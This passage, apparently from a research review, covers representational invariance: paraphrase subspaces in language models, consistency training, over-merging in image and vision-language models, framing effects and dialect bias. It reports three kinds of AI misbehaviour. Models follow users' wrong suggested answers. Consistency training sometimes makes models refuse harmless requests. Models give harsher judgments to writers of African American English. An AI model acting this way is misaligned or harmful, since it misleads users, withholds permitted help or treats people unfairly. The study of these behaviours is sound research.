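In the one Llama example that Dasgupta and colleagues show, the separation is strongest in the middle to late layers. The unadjusted ratios rise with depth, but the method may cause part of this rise. It finds the directions from only ten paraphrases per group, so a space with thousands of dimensions has many directions in which none of the ten differ. In those directions the ratio is $v^\top S_m v/\epsilon$ for a unit vector $v$, which grows with the square of the length of the model's vectors. Von Strauss found that these vectors get longer with depth. Dasgupta and colleagues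 reduce this bias by rescaling the ratios within each layer before they choose layers.

They tested the directions on the other half of each group's sentences. In nine models, they replaced the part of a sentence's vector inside the invariant subspace with the same part from another sentence, and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new outputs. The divergence was 0.03–0.05 when the replacement came from a paraphrase, 0.34–0.43 when it came from a sentence in the same group with another meaning, and about 0.98 when it came from a different group. Replacements from paraphrases necessarily change the vector less, because the method selects directions in which paraphrases barely differ. But the result shows that the selection works for new wordings of the same sentence.

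Replacing the rest of the vector also changed the output noticeably, even between paraphrases, and Dasgupta and colleagues think this part carries some meaning as well as wording.

Their directions are specific to one starting sentence. Ahtesham and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Atoms*, looked for 256 directions, called atoms, that work for all sentences. If the columns of $A$ are the atoms, and $\Delta_m$ and $\Delta_w$ are differences that come from meaning and wording, training mainly reduces

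$$\lVert \Delta_m - A\alpha \rVert^2 \quad \text{and} \quad \lVert A^\top \Delta_w \rVert^2,$$

where $\alpha$ has at most 32 non-zero entries. The first term is small if a few atoms can reconstruct each change of meaning. The second is small if paraphrases barely move the vector along any atom.

Ahtesham and Zhong measure the separation by dividing the squared movement along the atoms for changes of meaning by the squared movement for paraphrases. A ratio above 1 means the atoms respond more to meaning than to wording. Across seven models, atoms trained with a penalty on movement from paraphrases scored between 1.05 and 2.05. Atoms trained only to reconstruct changes of meaning scored between 0.58 and 1.02, so the penalty was necessary.

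Random directions scored only 0.57–0.86. On average, a paraphrase seems to have moved the whole vector further than a change of meaning did. This is less surprising given that the paraphrases included questions, imperatives and wordy versions, while a change of meaning could be as small as a different number. Overall distance is therefore a poor guide to whether these models distinguish paraphrases from changes of meaning.

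Two tests used material that was absent from training. When the researchers withheld entire groups of sentences, scores ranged from 0.96 to 1.76, and only DeepSeek-MoE scored below 1. When they withheld two of the eight paraphrase styles at a time, every model scored above 1. The separation was weakest for simplified and wordy paraphrases, perhaps because shortening or expanding a sentence often changes its meaning.

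The atoms also affect the output. Removing the active ones from a sentence with a changed meaning typically reduced the divergence between the model's predictions for that sentence and for the original by 7–29%. Removing inactive atoms, scaled to the same size, had almost no effect.

The atoms were much less useful for identifying a sentence from its paraphrase. Ahtesham and Zhong searched among 1,400 starting sentences for the one closest to each paraphrase, using only the atom coordinates. The correct sentence came first 29–46% of the time, compared with 20–29% for the same number of ordinary principal components. This is far above chance, but most paraphrases were closest to the wrong sentence. The two papers share an author and use similar artificial sentences, so neither independently confirms the other.

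Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, gave models the same texts or images with different instructions, such as asking for a story's topic or its emotion. Changing what the instruction asked for barely affected the early layers but had an increasing effect in later ones. Adding one fixed vector to every item's representation explained the largest share of the change, but reproducing how the model grouped items for the new task required a more flexible linear map. These maps remained largely stable when the researchers reworded the new instruction, which suggests that different wordings of an instruction affect the network's processing in similar ways.

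### Consistency training

Developers can also train a model directly to ignore a change in the prompt. Consistency training starts with a clean prompt, such as "What is 2 + 2? (A) 5 (B) 4", and a copy with an added cue, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?" A cue is text that suggests an answer without giving valid evidence for it.

In the output version, which Chua and colleagues introduced, the model first answers the clean prompt. The developer then fine-tunes the model to give the same answer to the altered prompt. No one has to write a correct answer, but the method assumes that the model behaves well on the clean prompt.

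The activation version, which Irpan and colleagues introduced, trains the model's internal vectors. Let $h_{\theta,t,l}(x)$ be the vector at position $t$ and layer $l$ for weights $\theta$, and let $\theta_0$ be the weights before this training. The loss is the average over layers and positions of

$$\lVert h_{\theta,t,l}(x_{\text{cue}}) - h_{\theta_0,t,l}(x_{\text{clean}}) \rVert^2.$$

The average includes only the tokens the two prompts share at the end, because training on all positions made the model behave erratically. The loss has no negative examples, but collapsing all representations to a single vector would not minimize it, because the targets come from the starting model and stay distinct.

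Before trying this, Irpan and colleagues checked whether matching the vectors would help. They ran Gemma 2 2B on the altered prompt and patched in its activations from the clean one. Patching all layers raised the rate at which the model avoided the suggested wrong answer from 49% to 86%. Patching only layer 20 raised it to 65%, so the cue must also affect the answer by routes that a patch at one layer doesn't block.

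The table gives the results of training. The first three columns of numbers show how often each model avoided a suggested wrong answer, and the last three show its accuracy on the unaltered MMLU questions.

| Model | Avoided, before | Avoided, output version | Avoided, activation version | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, output version | Accuracy, activation version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 61.6% | 58.6% |
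| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 76.9% | 78.7% | 77.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |

Both versions clearly reduced sycophancy in the Gemma models, usually with little effect on accuracy. The results were weaker for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest model. The activation version reduced its sycophancy by 0.7 points, which is within the margin of error, and its accuracy by 2.5 points. The output version reduced sycophancy by 3.2 points and accuracy by 1.2 points. Training Gemini on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 instead of its own cut its accuracy to 66.4%. Irpan and colleagues also found that consistency training made models refuse harmful requests more reliably, but sometimes made them refuse harmless ones too.

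The two versions seem to work differently. In Gemma 3 4B, the output version moved the vectors for the clean and altered prompts further apart, even though the model's answers became more consistent. The activation version kept the vectors close but hardly reduced the loss that the output version minimises. Training a network to answer two inputs alike therefore doesn't necessarily make it represent them alike.

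### Cues that deserve weight

A user who suggests an answer is sometimes right, and a model that ignores every suggestion will then miss useful information. Suppose a question has four options, the user names option B, and the user is right with probability $r$. If the user's mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options and are independent of the model's, the odds that B is correct should change by a factor of

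$$\frac{r}{(1-r)/3}.$$

For a user who is right 80% of the time, the factor is 12. If the model gave B a probability of 0.3 before seeing the suggestion, it should raise that to about 0.84 afterward. Ignoring the suggestion is right only when the factor is 1, which means the user is guessing and is right 25% of the time.

Gupta and colleagues tested whether consistency training teaches this distinction. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with four methods: the output and activation versions, one that matches the network's attention patterns, and one that uses reinforcement learning to match how often the model gives the suggested letter with and without the cue. All the training cues came before the question. The suggested answer was correct for 239 of the 1,213 questions (about 20%), so ignoring the cue was close to the best policy on these data.

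All four methods made the models follow wrong suggestions less often, but they reduced the following of correct suggestions by about as much. The clearest comparison used questions that a model answered wrongly without a suggestion, then added a suggestion of either the correct answer or a different wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind more than half the time. The drop in this rate for correct suggestions, minus the drop for wrong ones, ranged from −0.02 to 0.07 across the methods.

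The training targets help explain this. The output version trains the model to repeat its own answer to the clean prompt, even when that answer is wrong and the cue is right. Gemma's own answer was wrong on 144 of the 239 questions with correct cues, and Llama's was wrong on 114.

The effect also depended on the cue's position in the prompt. All four methods worked well when the cue came first, as in training. When it came at the end, the activation and attention versions removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow wrong suggestions. Reinforcement learning on Llama depended least on position. Placing the training cues at several positions made the output version also work when the cue came at the end, but that version still suppressed correct suggestions as well as wrong ones.

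Gupta and colleagues also examined a small set of attention heads that carry the influence of cues to the answer. After training, resetting these heads to their values on the clean prompt corrected 60–91% of the errors that cues still caused, while resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. So training appears to have weakened the effect of cues without removing the mechanism that carries it. In a control experiment, fine-tuning Gemma on its own answers with no cues in the prompts produced about two thirds of the output version's reduction in following the trained cue, so much of that reduction didn't depend on pairing clean and altered prompts. On Llama, the same control made the model follow cues more.

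Two variants of the output version took a cue's correctness into account, but neither solved the problem. One shifted the target answers towards the suggestion, as if it were right with a fixed probability. The other corrected wrong target answers when the suggestion was right and dropped them when the suggestion was also wrong. Both preserved more of the influence of correct suggestions, but also more of the influence of wrong ones. Rewarding correct answers directly may be more promising. Gupta and colleagues cite work by Qian Wang and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning with cues that were correct half the time. The resulting models still performed well when the cue was right.

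These results come from two small models that answered with a single letter. Larger models that reason before answering might learn to be more selective, but there is some evidence against this. According to Gupta and colleagues, Tang and Khanna trained two reasoning models with 32 billion weights on a similar target and found that the models agreed less with users who suggested the correct answer.

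Consistency training can increase sycophancy. Africa and Mani tested it on models that were already sycophantic, and Gupta and colleagues report that the models became more sycophantic, significantly so with the activation version. The method trains a model to copy its own behaviour on clean prompts, so it can reinforce faults in that behaviour. Irpan and colleagues recognise this risk in their work on harmful requests, and they kept only clean prompts that the model had handled safely.

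### Self-consistency as a training goal

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should train language models for consistency much more widely. Standard training scores each answer separately, so it can miss faults that appear only when someone compares answers. For example, a sycophantic reply may look reasonable on its own, even though the same model gives the opposite reply to a user with the opposite opinion.

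Their proposal is to score related inputs together. Let $R(x_1, x_2)$ be a relation between two inputs and $S(y_1, y_2)$ the relation that their answers should then have. A consistency score $c$ is 0 if the answers satisfy $S$ whenever the inputs satisfy $R$, and −1 otherwise. Training maximises the usual objective plus

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[c(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2)\big],$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight on consistency. For paraphrases, $S$ requires answers with the same meaning. For two contradictory statements, it requires contradictory answers, so a model that accepts "The dog is asleep" should reject "The dog is awake". Reordered options fit the same scheme, because the letter should change with the position of the chosen option.

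Pres and colleagues address the objection that someone still has to specify the relations and find suitable inputs. They reply that judging whether two answers are consistent is easier than writing correct answers, and that language models can do much of the judging. Another objection is that a model could become consistent by giving vague or overcautious answers to everything. They agree that this is a risk and recommend combining consistency with ordinary training for helpfulness, or limiting how far training can move the model from its starting point.

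Pres and colleagues also accept that consistency could make a model too rigid where context matters, and say experiments will have to show when this happens. They argue that some loss of accuracy might be worthwhile in high-stakes settings if the model becomes easier to predict and audit. Another objection is that general-purpose networks trained on more data have often outperformed designs with built-in symmetries. They answer that their method constrains the model's behaviour but not its architecture.

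Gupta and colleagues' results show that it is hard to choose the right relation. For sycophancy, Pres and colleagues count two prompts as equivalent if they have the same meaning but reveal different user preferences, and require equivalent answers. That is reasonable when the preference has nothing to do with the question, but too strict when the user has relevant knowledge. Their framework could use a different relation that lets the answer change in proportion to the user's reliability. But the developer would then need to know how reliable users are or which answers are correct, and part of the method's appeal is that it can often work without any external source of truth.

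## Over-merging: when different situations are treated as the same

Consistency training made models ignore correct suggestions along with wrong ones. The other kinds of training that bring equivalent inputs together can also bring together inputs that should be treated differently.

### Class labels

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed how much information about an image a classifier's output can leave out. They built an invertible classifier $F$, so its final vector $z = (z_s, z_n)$ determines the image exactly. The part $z_s$ contains one score per category, and the classifier does not use the rest, $z_n$, to choose a category.

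The researchers took $z_s$ from one image and $\tilde{z}_n$ from another and ran the network backwards:

$$x^* = F^{-1}(z_s, \tilde{z}_n).$$

The resulting image has exactly the same scores as the first image but looks like the second. This worked for handwritten digits and for photographs from ImageNet, where all 1,000 scores stayed the same. The classifier was about as accurate as standard ones, with an ImageNet error rate of 29.5%, versus 30.4% for ResNet18. Gradient descent also found images like these for an ordinary, non-invertible network, although their scores matched only approximately.

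The over-merging here is confined to the scores. The unused part $z_n$ still contains the difference, and a separate classifier trained on it predicted the category even better than the original did. Jacobsen and colleagues explain this by splitting the information that an image $x$ carries about its label $y$:

$$I(y;x) = I(y;z_s) + I(y;z_n \mid z_s).$$

Ordinary training increases only the first term. Once a few features in $z_s$ predict the label, the loss does not push the network to add others. The researchers tested this by adding a single pixel to each handwritten digit, at a position that indicated the label. The invertible network made no errors on the training images, but it misclassified 57% of test images without the pixel. They then trained a second classifier to predict the label from $z_n$, while training the main network to prevent this. This moves all information about the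 label into $z_s$, and the error rate fell to 35%.

### Robustness to small changes

An attacker can often change a classifier's answer by altering an image imperceptibly. To prevent this, developers train classifiers to give the same answer for all images within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the original, often measured by the largest change to any pixel. But the size of a change doesn't determine whether it changes the correct answer. Suppose a harmless smudge on a digit has size 0.4, while a pen stroke that turns a 3 into a 5 has size 0.3. No value of $\varepsilon$ works for both, because a classifier trained with $\varepsilon$ below 0.4 may still react to the smudge, and one trained with $\varepsilon$ of 0.3 or more is trained to ignore the stroke.

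Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues found this trade-off in real classifiers of handwritten digits (*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, 2020). One classifier was mathematically guaranteed to label at least 87% of test images correctly under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The researchers used an automated method to alter 100 images within this limit and asked people what digits they saw. The classifier kept the original label for 96% of the images but agreed with people on only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). It agreed with people on 12% of the 50 images that one researcher altered by hand. The guarantee is valid, but it treats the original label as correct after any change within the limit, even if people now see a different digit.

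For the automatically altered images that people gave a new label, an ordinary classifier matched that label 51% of the time, compared with 8–27% for five robust classifiers. Training against larger changes increased the disagreement with people.

The training data partly explain how such classifiers can still score well on standard tests. The digits are centred and clean, so a crude feature such as the number of bright pixels helps identify an 8, and small changes to the image barely affect that number. Adding rotated and shifted copies to the training data made the robust classifiers agree with people more often, but those trained against large changes still did worse than the ordinary classifier.

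### Model metamers

Jacobsen and Tramèr and their colleagues compared a network's answers with what people see. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) examined the stages before the answer in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They started from random noise and adjusted it by gradient descent until it produced nearly the same activations at a chosen stage as a natural image or recording. They call the result a model metamer, after the term for physically different lights that look the same colour to people. Activations that match at one stage of such a network also match at all later stages.

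People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. For ten standard image networks, people's accuracy fell from stage to stage and was near chance for the latest stages, although the networks recognised the metamers as well as they recognised the natural images. Two speech-recognition networks gave similar results when people had to pick the spoken word from 793 options. Four image networks trained without labels to represent altered copies of an image alike also gave similar results, so labels are not the only cause.

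Many late-stage metamers look like noise, so they show that a network can respond to a particular noise pattern as it does to a dog, but not that it confuses two natural scenes. Much of this invariance seems specific to each network. When people could not recognise a network's metamers, other networks usually couldn't either, so the task probably doesn't require this invariance.

Training against small adversarial changes made metamers easier for people to recognise, though still harder than natural images. Tramèr and colleagues found that such training makes over-merging worse, but both findings may be right because the methods differed. Tramèr and colleagues tested only small changes and looked only at the network's final answer, whereas Feather and colleagues allowed changes of any size and matched the activations of a whole stage. Robust training could make a network respond less to noise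 patterns and also make it respond too little to a pen stroke that changes what the image shows.

### Augmentation and separate embedding spaces

Data augmentation deliberately removes information, as when colour distortion made a network lose the background's hue. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, measured this loss for image orientation. They trained contrastive networks on 100 ImageNet categories, then trained a linear classifier on the representations to identify which of four orientations each image had. Adding random rotations to the augmentations cut the classifier's accuracy from 61.1% to 43.3% (chance is 25%). Object recognition accuracy also fell, from 81.0% to 79.4%.

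Their remedy is to use several embedding spaces, each with its own contrastive loss. A shared network computes one representation, and a separate small network maps it into each space. One space is invariant to all the augmentations, and each of the others is invariant to all but one. In the rotation space, two copies of a photograph with the same rotation but different colours form a positive pair, while copies at other angles count as negatives. In the colour space, positive pairs must match in colour but may differ in rotation. The shared representation has to retain both orientation and colour to serve all the spaces. With this method, the classifier identified orientation with 65.2% accuracy and objects with 80.2%.

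The method also helped classify 1,010 species of plants and animals, a task where colour can be decisive. Accuracy rose from 36.2% for the standard contrastive network to 46.1% for a version that combined all the spaces. Separating the invariances accounted for less than half of this gain. When Xiao and colleagues gave the standard method the same augmentations and several output networks, it reached 43.4%, compared with 45.9% for theirs.

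Separate spaces protect only the distinctions a developer has chosen. In these experiments, mirror-image flips had no space of their own, so the loss did not penalize the network for discarding whether an animal faces left or right.

### Images that CLIP confuses

CLIP learns from captions, which seldom mention details such as the direction an animal faces. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong and colleagues (2024) looked for pairs of clearly different photographs that CLIP represents almost identically. The pairs they chose had a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, which learns from images alone. They then wrote 300 simple questions about 150 of these pairs, such as whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Models got credit for a pair only if they answered both of its questions correctly, so guessing would score 25%. All the multimodal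 models tested except GPT-4V and Gemini scored lower than that.

Models built on CLIP, such as LLaVA-1.5, tended to fail on the same kinds of detail as CLIP. Tong and colleagues suggest that CLIP's encoder could be a bottleneck for these models. *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (Li, Koh and Du, 2024) showed that the encoder often retains these details. CLIP compares an image with a caption using one vector that summarizes the whole image. LLaVA-1.5 uses the same encoder with unchanged weights but passes 576 vectors to its language model, one for each patch of the image. The table shows how often each model matched both members of a pair correctly.

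| What differs within the pair | Guessing | CLIP | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object on the left or right | 25% | 1.9% | 93.2% |
| Order of the same words in the captions | 25% | 27.8% | 39.8% |
| Details in CLIP's blind pairs | 25% | 20.7% | 49.6% |

CLIP's pair score of 1.9% is far below chance because it nearly always chose the same caption for both photographs. Doing this gets half of the single photographs right, so CLIP scored 49.0% on those, which looks like random guessing. Only the pair score shows that CLIP treats the two photographs as the same.

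Li and colleagues trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 on the summary vector alone, and its left–right score was 8.7%. An otherwise similar version with all the patches scored 68.9%. The detail is therefore present in the patch vectors but hard to recover from the summary. Even with the patches, LLaVA-1.5 failed on half of the blind pairs.

Newer encoders do better on blind pairs. In Tong and colleagues' tests, the original CLIP scored 19.3%, while SigLIP, a later model with a modified contrastive loss, scored up to 37.8%. The best model scored 39.3%. CLIP did worse partly because the researchers chose pairs that it confuses. Larger models and more data helped with only two of nine kinds of detail, colour and state.

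Other training signals can add some of the missing detail. *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) improved three CLIP models' scores by 2 to 3 percentage points by aligning their representations with DINOv2's, and *un²CLIP* (2025) also reports clear gains from fine-tuning. SigLIP 2 adds masked prediction, in which the network predicts hidden parts of an image, and self-distillation, in which it learns from its own outputs. According to *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (2026), these additions improve local features and the ability to locate objects. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a multimodal model averaged 53.1 with SigLIP 2 and 49.8 with CLIP at the same image resolution. That average covers general benchmarks, so it doesn't show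 how well SigLIP 2 separates blind pairs.

### Captions with "no"

CLIP's text encoder makes a similar error with negation. In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025), Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues tested whether models could choose the correct description of an image from four options. On one set of photographs, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct description stated what was present, but only 3% of the time when it stated what was absent.

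The second figure is so far below the 25% expected from guessing because the wrong options often name something in the image. For a photograph of a dog, "This image does not include a cat" is true and "This image does not include a dog" is false. A model that ignores "not" will score the false description higher because it mentions the dog. Enlarging the image encoder from 86 million to 632 million weights did not help, and SigLIP did no better than CLIP.

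CLIP's training may explain its trouble with negation. *Know "No" Better* (2025) found that captions with negation are rare in CLIP's training data and often don't fit their images. *Not Just What's There* (2026) cites an estimate that at most 0.7% of captions contain negation. In training, CLIP also usually has to pick an image's caption from a random batch, where the objects named are enough to identify it.

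Alhamoud and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP models on millions of artificial captions with negation. Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions improved by 28% according to the paper's abstract and 40% according to its introduction. But an earlier model trained specifically on negation, ConCLIP, had learned to give nearly the same vector to every caption of the form "This image includes A but not B", whatever A and B were.

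With the training method in *HANCLIP* (2026), the best model found the right image for a caption with negation on its first attempt 46.3% of the time, up from 43.8%. In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues caution that such retrieval scores are unreliable because they don't show whether a model has understood the negation. They also found a direction in CLIP's embedding space associated with negation. Shifting representations along it made CLIP respond to negation better without fine-tuning. CLIP therefore seems to encode some of the difference between "dog" and "no dog" but give it too little weight.

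### Local answers in multilingual models

The right emergency number may depend on the language of the question, while the percentage of water in the human body doesn't. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) tested whether bringing a model's representations of different languages closer together makes it lose answers that should vary by language. The study applied four alignment methods to a Gemma model with 12 billion weights and evaluated it in Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic. One method used a contrastive loss to pull together the middle-layer vectors of translations. Another only added a vector pointing towards English while the model was running.

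On academic and professional questions, the four methods improved average accuracy by 0.3 to 2.3 percentage points. The researchers also tested questions about local customs with the country's name removed, so that only the language indicated the place. All four methods lowered accuracy on these questions, by up to 3.4 points. After the methods that involved training, the models also chose answers associated with the United States or Britain more often.

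These drops are small, and a question's language doesn't always show which country is meant. The test scores all questions in Spanish against answers that are right for Spain, so an answer that is right in Mexico could count as an error.

The models kept some of their local knowledge. Han and colleagues computed the average difference between the vectors for questions with and without the country's name, then added it to the middle layer of one aligned model. Accuracy on local questions rose from 46.9% to 48.1%, while accuracy on general questions fell only from 59.7% to 59.6%. Adding the English vector in a middle layer and the local vector in a deeper one gave a better balance. Because steering did not fully undo the damage, the researchers conclude that alignment permanently erased some cultural knowledge. This is weak evidence, since adding a vector to a layer is a crude way to recover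 knowledge.

### Choosing which distinctions to keep

In all these cases, training did not reward the network for keeping the distinction it lost. Category labels and captions mostly don't reward it, and the same may be true of next-move prediction when networks group Othello boards by their legal moves. Augmentation and contrastive training on translations penalise the distinction. More training of the same kind is therefore unlikely to restore it.

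No general measure of similarity can determine which distinctions to keep. A measure that always placed images with the same label closer together than images with different labels would let a program classify any image by copying the label of its nearest example. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is therefore as hard as solving the classification task. The remedies above rely on people to choose which distinctions matter, through a list of augmentations, captions with negation, or questions that name a country. Jacobsen and colleagues' method needs no such list, but it preserves only what helps to predict the labels, which people also chose.

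Training that rewards a distinction may still not teach a model to make it. Li and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on LLaVA-1.5's training data, with extra captions that swapped "left" and "right", and its left–right score stayed at about 1%. The encoder's weights were frozen in this experiment, but unfreezing them for SigLIP did not help either. The way a model combines image patches can therefore matter as much as which distinctions its training rewards.

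Over-merging can look like success on tests that compare only equivalent inputs, as with the imaginary network that gave every input the same vector. The classifier with the 87% guarantee appears almost perfect if every altered digit keeps its old label. A version of CLIP that ignores negation could match "no dog" with "without a dog" perfectly while also matching both with "a dog". A multilingual model that gives "911" as the emergency number in every language would get a perfect score for consistency.

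## When two descriptions are not really equivalent

Giving different answers to two inputs is an error only if the inputs are equivalent for the question being asked. Psychologists and philosophers who study human choice have found that equivalence can be hard to establish even when two descriptions logically imply each other.

### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people and choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group of 152 read about lives saved, and another of 155 read about deaths.

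| Description | Sure programme | Gamble | Chose the sure programme | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 are saved | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that none are | 72% | 28% |
| Deaths | 400 die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do | 22% | 78% |

If 200 of 600 people survive, 400 die, so both groups chose between the same two programmes. Tversky and Kahneman hold that a rational preference should not reverse when only the description changes. This principle is now usually called description invariance.

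In *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) report a smaller effect when the same people read both versions of a slightly modified problem. The sure programme was chosen by 71% of participants in the version about lives saved and 55% in the version about deaths, and about 20% changed their choice. These figures exclude the 47% who failed a comprehension question.

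Some researchers deny that the two descriptions are equivalent. "200 people will be saved" doesn't say what happens to the other 400, and a reader could take "200" to mean "at least 200". When Kühberger stated both halves of the sure outcome in a 1995 experiment, the framing effect disappeared. McKenzie and colleagues doubt that the "at least" reading explains much, since similar effects occur with gambles for money, where that reading is implausible.

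### Word choice as evidence

A listener can learn from a statement's content and also from the speaker's choice of wording. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, therefore distinguish logical equivalence from information equivalence. Two descriptions are information equivalent if the speaker's choice between them supports no inference relevant to the decision. On their account, only descriptions equivalent in this stronger sense have to lead to the same decision.

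Speakers choose their words systematically. In an experiment Sher and McKenzie describe in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, participants rolled a die six times and reported the result. Some dice had one black side and five white ones, and others had the reverse. When black came up three times, 83% of participants whose die had one black side reported how often black had come up, compared with 36% of those whose die had five. People tended to mention the colour that had appeared more often than expected.

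Listeners respond to this habit. Other participants poured water from a full cup into an empty one and were then asked to hand over "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup". Those asked for a half-empty cup were more likely to hand over the one that had been full. Questionnaires showed that the participants had not guessed the purpose of the task.

Honda, Shirasuna and colleagues (2018), in *Do People Explicitly Make a Frame Choice Based on the Reference Point?*, provide numbers for a worked example. They told 200 Japanese participants about a 500 ml glass that now held 250 ml. When the glass had started full, 79% chose "half empty" as the more natural description. When it had started empty, 60% did. Suppose a listener initially thinks that the glass is as likely to have started full as empty. By Bayes' rule,

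$$P(\text{started full} \mid \text{“half empty”}) = \frac{0.79 \times 0.5}{0.79 \times 0.5 + 0.60 \times 0.5} \approx 0.57,$$

$$P(\text{started full} \mid \text{“half full”}) = \frac{0.21 \times 0.5}{0.21 \times 0.5 + 0.40 \times 0.5} \approx 0.34.$$

The two statements agree on how much water is in the glass, but they rightly lead to different beliefs about how full the glass was before. "Half full" is the stronger evidence here because these participants chose it less often. In the earlier studies that McKenzie and colleagues review, speakers normally described containers by how full they were, so "half empty" was the stronger evidence.

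The same inference can affect decisions. If a doctor says that 85% of patients survive a treatment, rather than that 15% die, the patient has some reason to think the treatment does better than the usual one. A competing explanation, which Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the traditional one, is that positive words simply evoke positive associations. A basketball experiment by Leong and colleagues, which McKenzie and colleagues review, supports the view that inference plays a role. People rated a player more highly when told that he "made 40% of shots" than when told that he "missed 60%". The difference was much smaller among people who knew a lot about basketball, who presumably had less need to guess what a typical player achieves. The wording of a medical problem affected these experts as much as it affected everyone else.

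Information leakage explains the disease problem less well. Both programmes are described in the same terms, so leakage can account for the result only if there is a reason why talking about lives saved would favour the sure programme over the gamble. In a preliminary experiment by Sher and McKenzie, participants read complete descriptions, stated a preference, and then described each programme for a committee. Of those who preferred the sure programme, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. But participants described the two programmes separately, and they usually mentioned both survivors and deaths for the gamble, so the result doesn't apply directly to the original problem.

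Writers choose between "half full" and "half empty" for a reason, so their choice helps predict the text that follows. Next-token prediction therefore rewards a language model for distinguishing the two phrases.

### Bermúdez's defence of framing effects

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that some framing effects are rational even when the wording provides no new information. In *Against extensionality* (Bermúdez, 2022), he considers people who know that two descriptions pick out one outcome and still value it differently under each. If $F_1(o)$ and $F_2(o)$ are two descriptions of outcome $o$, and $A$ is an alternative, the pattern is

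$$F_1(o) \succ A \succ F_2(o),$$

where $\succ$ means "is preferred to". Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical.

Bermúdez's main example is Agamemnon, who in Aeschylus's play must sacrifice his daughter so that the Greek fleet can sail. Agamemnon prefers following the will of the goddess Artemis to failing his ships and people, and he prefers failing them to murdering his daughter. Yet he knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez argues that each description brings out reasons that the other hides, and that a rational person facing a complicated decision should be sensitive to all of them. On this view, the conflicting preferences are rational because they come from rational deliberation.

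He also says that reframing is useful in practice. In one experiment he cites, children could have a treat immediately or wait for a larger reward. Those who thought of marshmallows as white, puffy clouds waited 13 minutes on average, while those who thought of them as yummy and chewy waited five. An adult could similarly resist temptation by thinking of a later reward as proof of having resisted.

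Fisher (2022), in *Defining preferences over framed outcomes does not secure agents' rationality*, objects that these people know both descriptions refer to the same outcome, which undermines the claim that their preferences concern only described outcomes. A commentary that Zultan (2022) co-wrote argues that Bermúdez confuses preferences over outcomes with preferences over aspects of outcomes. On this view, Agamemnon values both obedience and his daughter's life and faces an ordinary trade-off between them, so his choice is painful but his preferences don't reverse. Bermúdez's account also leaves Agamemnon without a decision, because he can only sacrifice his daughter or refuse, and each option looks worse under one of the descriptions.

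McKenzie and colleagues defend framing effects in a way that avoids this problem, by arguing that rational preferences can be incomplete. Suppose someone scores options on two attributes and considers one point on the first attribute to be worth somewhere between two and three points on the second. An option that scores $(5, 5)$ is then better than one that scores $(4, 6)$, but the person's values do not rank $(5, 5)$ against $(4, 7.5)$. If the wording determines the choice in such a case, neither choice is a mistake, because neither option is better by the person's own standards.

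### Information that should not count

Some differences between descriptions carry no relevant information. If a program shuffles the options of a multiple-choice question at random, the letter next to an option is not evidence about whether it is correct. Other differences, such as the one between "half full" and "half empty", carry information that a listener is right to use. Still other differences carry information that a decision-maker ought to ignore. A defendant's dialect may be good evidence of where they grew up, but a court should not use it to decide whether they are guilty.

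In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues tested how language models respond to such a difference. They gave models including GPT-4 texts in African American English and Standard American English, and asked about their writers without mentioning race. In one set, each pair of texts had the same meaning. The models associated the African American English texts with more negative traits and less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical trial where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models chose conviction 68.7% of the time for African American English and 62.1% for Standard American English. In a hypothetical murder case, they chose the death penalty over a life sentence 27.7% and 22.8% of the time, respectively.

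When the researchers asked about African Americans directly, the models' answers were much more positive. Larger models and models trained on human feedback showed less open prejudice, but their responses to dialect did not improve in the same way. The training apparently changed the models' statements about race without removing the associations that dialect triggers.

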